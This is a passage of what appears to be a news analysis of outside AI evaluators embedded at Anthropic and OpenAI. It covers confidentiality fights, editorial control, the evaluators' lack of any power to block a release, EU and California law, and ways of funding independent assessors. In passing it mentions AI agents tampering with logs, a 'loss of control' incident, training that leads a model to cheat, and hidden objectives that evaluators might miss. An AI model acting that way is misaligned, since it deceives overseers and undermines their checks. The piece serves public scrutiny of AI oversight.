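Anthropic's terms for METR also followed a difficult negotiation. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, more than three weeks after Amodei's essay, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. By 8 October Anthropic's position towards some evaluators appeared to have softened. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it did reserve the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was seeking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

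The sources were anonymous, but the companies acknowledged part of what they said. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted the right to approve new evaluators, and Reuters saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

A company can influence an evaluator's report without editing it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access and "know that it comes at a cost". After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood said that worry about deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Even when redactions are marked, readers can't tell where an evaluator chose to soften its wording.

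That investigation also shows why evaluators value a good relationship with the company. OpenAI at first offered the team only two days on its premises. The team received a more complete set of transcripts on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps. If it had antagonised OpenAI after two days, it might have written a blunter report with much less evidence.

### What the companies are afraid of

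Both companies worry that evaluators will carry their methods to a rival. They compete for customers, and both are considering selling shares to investors, who would be paying in large part for those methods. Even an honest evaluator might leak a technique, because someone who has seen it succeed at Anthropic may find it difficult to forget while advising OpenAI.

In a post on how it protects confidential information, METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, which means that even most METR staff can't see the material. Its team inside Anthropic is siloed, so METR staff who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team learns. Siloing reduces the risk of a leak, but it also prevents METR from using some of what its staff learn. If the team at Anthropic saw agents tampering with logs and colleagues had seen the same thing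 at OpenAI, both groups might fail to realise that the problem was common.

The companies have discussed stronger measures with evaluators, such as having employees observe the embedded team as it works and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer would make private interviews pointless. Separate teams seem more reasonable, although few people can do this work and each company's team would leave fewer available to others.

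Some secrecy also protects the public. A list of ways to defeat a model's safeguards against biological weapons would help people who want to build them. But the intellectual property a company most wants to protect can also be the evidence that matters most for judging risk, another person familiar with past dealings told Reuters. A new training method, for instance, might both put a model ahead of its rivals and lead it to cheat.

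Anthropic lets METR read much that the public can't, whereas OpenAI withholds more from its assessors. Infobae's report on the programme, *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), says that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons, so on some questions Apollo, like the public, may be relying on OpenAI's word.

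### Who can stop a release

The published accounts of these agreements don't mention any power for evaluators to halt a training run or block a release. In Baum and Laux's terms, the evaluators are neither a gate nor a switch, because the company can proceed whatever they conclude. Their influence comes from persuading managers, embarrassing the company in public, or giving a regulator a reason to act.

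The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026 and found a problem with its safeguards. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its own tests had confirmed this. The institute could not run adequate tests on the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), and OpenAI released the model anyway. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the problem had been dealt with in the released version.

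Being inside the company earlier should help, because an evaluator who finds a problem during training can raise it while it is still easy to fix and before anyone has announced a launch date. Managers still decide whether to act on the warning.

One problem with giving METR or Apollo a veto over releases is that neither answers to voters. There is also no agreed standard for how much risk is too much, and an evaluator who was wrong one time in twenty could hold up many harmless releases. A company could instead agree that if an evaluator raised a serious objection, it would wait, say, ten days and answer in writing before releasing the model. The company would still make the decision, but it couldn't later claim that nobody had warned it, and evaluators would have time to test the final safeguards.

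### What the law adds

European law comes closest to giving somebody the power to stop a model. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models commit to independent evaluations in addition to their own, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. The evaluator reports its findings but has no say over the model's release.

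Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, including through independent experts it appoints, and to fine the developer. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. An expert appointed by the Commission would be in a much stronger position than METR, because the Commission could fine a company that refused to cooperate. But the Commission's powers concern models on the European market, so it has no clear authority over a training run in California.

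California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, explain how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state, but it doesn't require them to let outsiders in. The law protects certain employees who report dangers, but an embedded evaluator works for someone else, so the protection from retaliation requested in the open letter would add to what the law provides.

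Two Californian bills from 2025 took different approaches to outside checks. As introduced, SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and that developers could use certification as a defence if sued over harm a certified model had caused. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers would have had a strong reason to seek it. They would also have had a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, and the main safeguard was the attorney general's power to revoke licences. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public have a way to report misconduct by them. Such a register can expose dishonest auditors, but it doesn't help auditors gain access to AI developers.

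Courts can force a company to disclose information to outsiders. In November California sued OpenAI, and the attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations. If the case continues, the state's lawyers could seek internal documents and question employees under oath, including employees who are not on Apollo's list. Litigation is slow and starts only after something has gone wrong, whereas the assessors inside OpenAI might see a problem while there is still time to fix it.

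### Paying assessors without giving the company control

METR is funded by donations instead of fees, but donors also have views that could influence an evaluator. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among the critics who say METR isn't really independent of Anthropic, because both have close ties to the AI safety movement. Donations free an evaluator from relying on a company's fees, but the company can still choose a different evaluator.

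Paying evaluators from a common fund would not make them fully independent if each company could still choose its own. If Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors all paid into a pool managed by a third party, an evaluator who criticised Anthropic would keep its share of the money, but Anthropic could ask for a different evaluator the next year. The fund's manager would need to appoint the evaluators as well as pay them. Government funding has a similar weakness, since a minister who wants domestic companies to beat foreign ones might prefer lenient evaluators. Fees set by law, like those that fund America's bank examiners, are harder for a company or a minister to withdraw quietly.

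Good experimental evidence supports taking both decisions away from the company under review, although it comes from a different industry. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues studied 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher.

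The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much the payment rule achieved by itself.

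AI companies could copy most of this. Anthropic's $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year, more than donors have recently promised METR, and Anthropic could pay that much into a fund that appoints evaluators independently. Random assignment would be harder because only a handful of organisations are qualified. The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to reproduce. An engineer can put a second probe into the same chimney, but a second team looking for a hidden objective might miss it for the same reason as the first, and the two teams' agreement would look like confirmation.
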